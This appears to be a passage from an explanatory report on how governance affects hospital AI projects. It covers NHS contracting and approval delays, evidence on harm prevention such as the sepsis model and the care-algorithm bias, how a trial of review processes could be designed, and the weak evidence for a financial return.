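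In two of the three networks, most of the delay came before anyone signed a contract. Choosing a supplier required panels of clinicians, IT specialists and other experts, some of whom doubted they could tell the bids apart. Unsuccessful suppliers queried the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. Networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their member trusts, so in some networks each trust completed its own. The hospitals were also busy with winter patients. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) gives the same range of four to ten months for the contracting delay.

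Governance approvals caused delays mainly after the contract was signed. Each trust had its own forms, meetings and procedures for data protection and patient safety, and many would not or could not accept paperwork in another trust's format. Staff had to repeat the work for every trust, and sometimes wait for a committee that seldom met. Meanwhile, the same teams were connecting the software to different imaging systems and training staff. Ramsay and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed to the delay, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to governance.

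The study suggests ways to speed up governance without weakening it. At one site, a clinical safety officer joined a longer project meeting to go through the hazard documents with the team, which sped up approval. Interviewees thought dedicated project managers made an important difference. Trusts could also agree on common forms so that staff would not have to describe the same product again for each neighbouring hospital, though every trust would still need to check its own systems and patients.

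The requirement to consider equality and inclusion when choosing a supplier added work for every network, but interviewees said it did not generally change the choice, and some saw it as box-ticking. The programme required trusts to report measures of the AI's impact, and seven networks had difficulty supplying these promptly, partly because many trusts could not automatically link data from different systems. Better data governance before the programme began would probably have saved time on this reporting.

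Ramsay and colleagues could not study the tools' effects on care because the tools arrived too late, so it is unknown how much the delay harmed patients. The programme's aims included faster diagnosis of lung cancer, which doctors in England often find late. If the tools work well, patients missed out on a benefit during the months of delay; otherwise, the delay spared hospitals some wasted effort.

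### Harm, completion and financial return

The strongest case for governance is that it can prevent harm, although most of the evidence is indirect. Outside testing found that the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, and an examination of the care management algorithm found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The vendors' own checks had not kept either problem from reaching patients. A hospital that tests locally has a good chance of catching faults this large. Estimating how many patients this would save is much harder, because it depends on whether staff would have relied on the faulty tool and whether patients would have suffered as a result.

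The link between governance and failure is more direct for privacy, because transferring data can itself be the harm. If the Royal Free had needed to justify each purpose before sending records to DeepMind, it would probably have kept most of them. But this case cannot show how often hospitals with such checks avoid similar mistakes.

There is no comparable evidence that governance gets more projects completed. Stanford's reviewers held back most of what they examined, which is sometimes the right decision, and separate approvals at each trust added work to the NHS programme. Clear ownership and reliable data could still help the projects that pass review. Canvas Medical's work on its note-drafting agent offers some support for this, though newer language models seem to account for most of the measured improvement.

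A randomised trial, as Hussein and colleagues recommend, could separate these influences, but it would have to be large. Suppose that 40% of AI projects succeed without a new review process and 50% with it. Researchers would need about 390 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At nine projects per hospital, that means at least 44 hospitals in each group, and more in practice because projects at the same hospital tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how to count projects that the review process stopped. Counting them as failures would almost guarantee a poor result for governance, while excluding them would favour committees that rejected every difficult project. The fairest approach would be to compare the total benefit, harm and cost of all the proposals each hospital received.

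A smaller trial could count serious faults in the tools staff were using, rather than injured patients, with the same outside team inspecting the tools at every hospital. These faults would be more common than injuries, so a difference would show up sooner.

Evidence of a financial return is the weakest. Black Book and Gartner sell research or advice to the organisations they survey, their respondents assessed their own success, and neither firm has published a comparison that rules out the influence of an organisation's size. Stanford's financial figures are projections made before the tools were in use. A finance director would get a better estimate from the hospital's own cost of installing a tool and the share of its past tools that brought no benefit. If a review costs $20,000 and an installation costs $200,000, reviewers have to prevent one useless installation in every ten proposals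 to cover their cost, provided they don't also reject a valuable tool.
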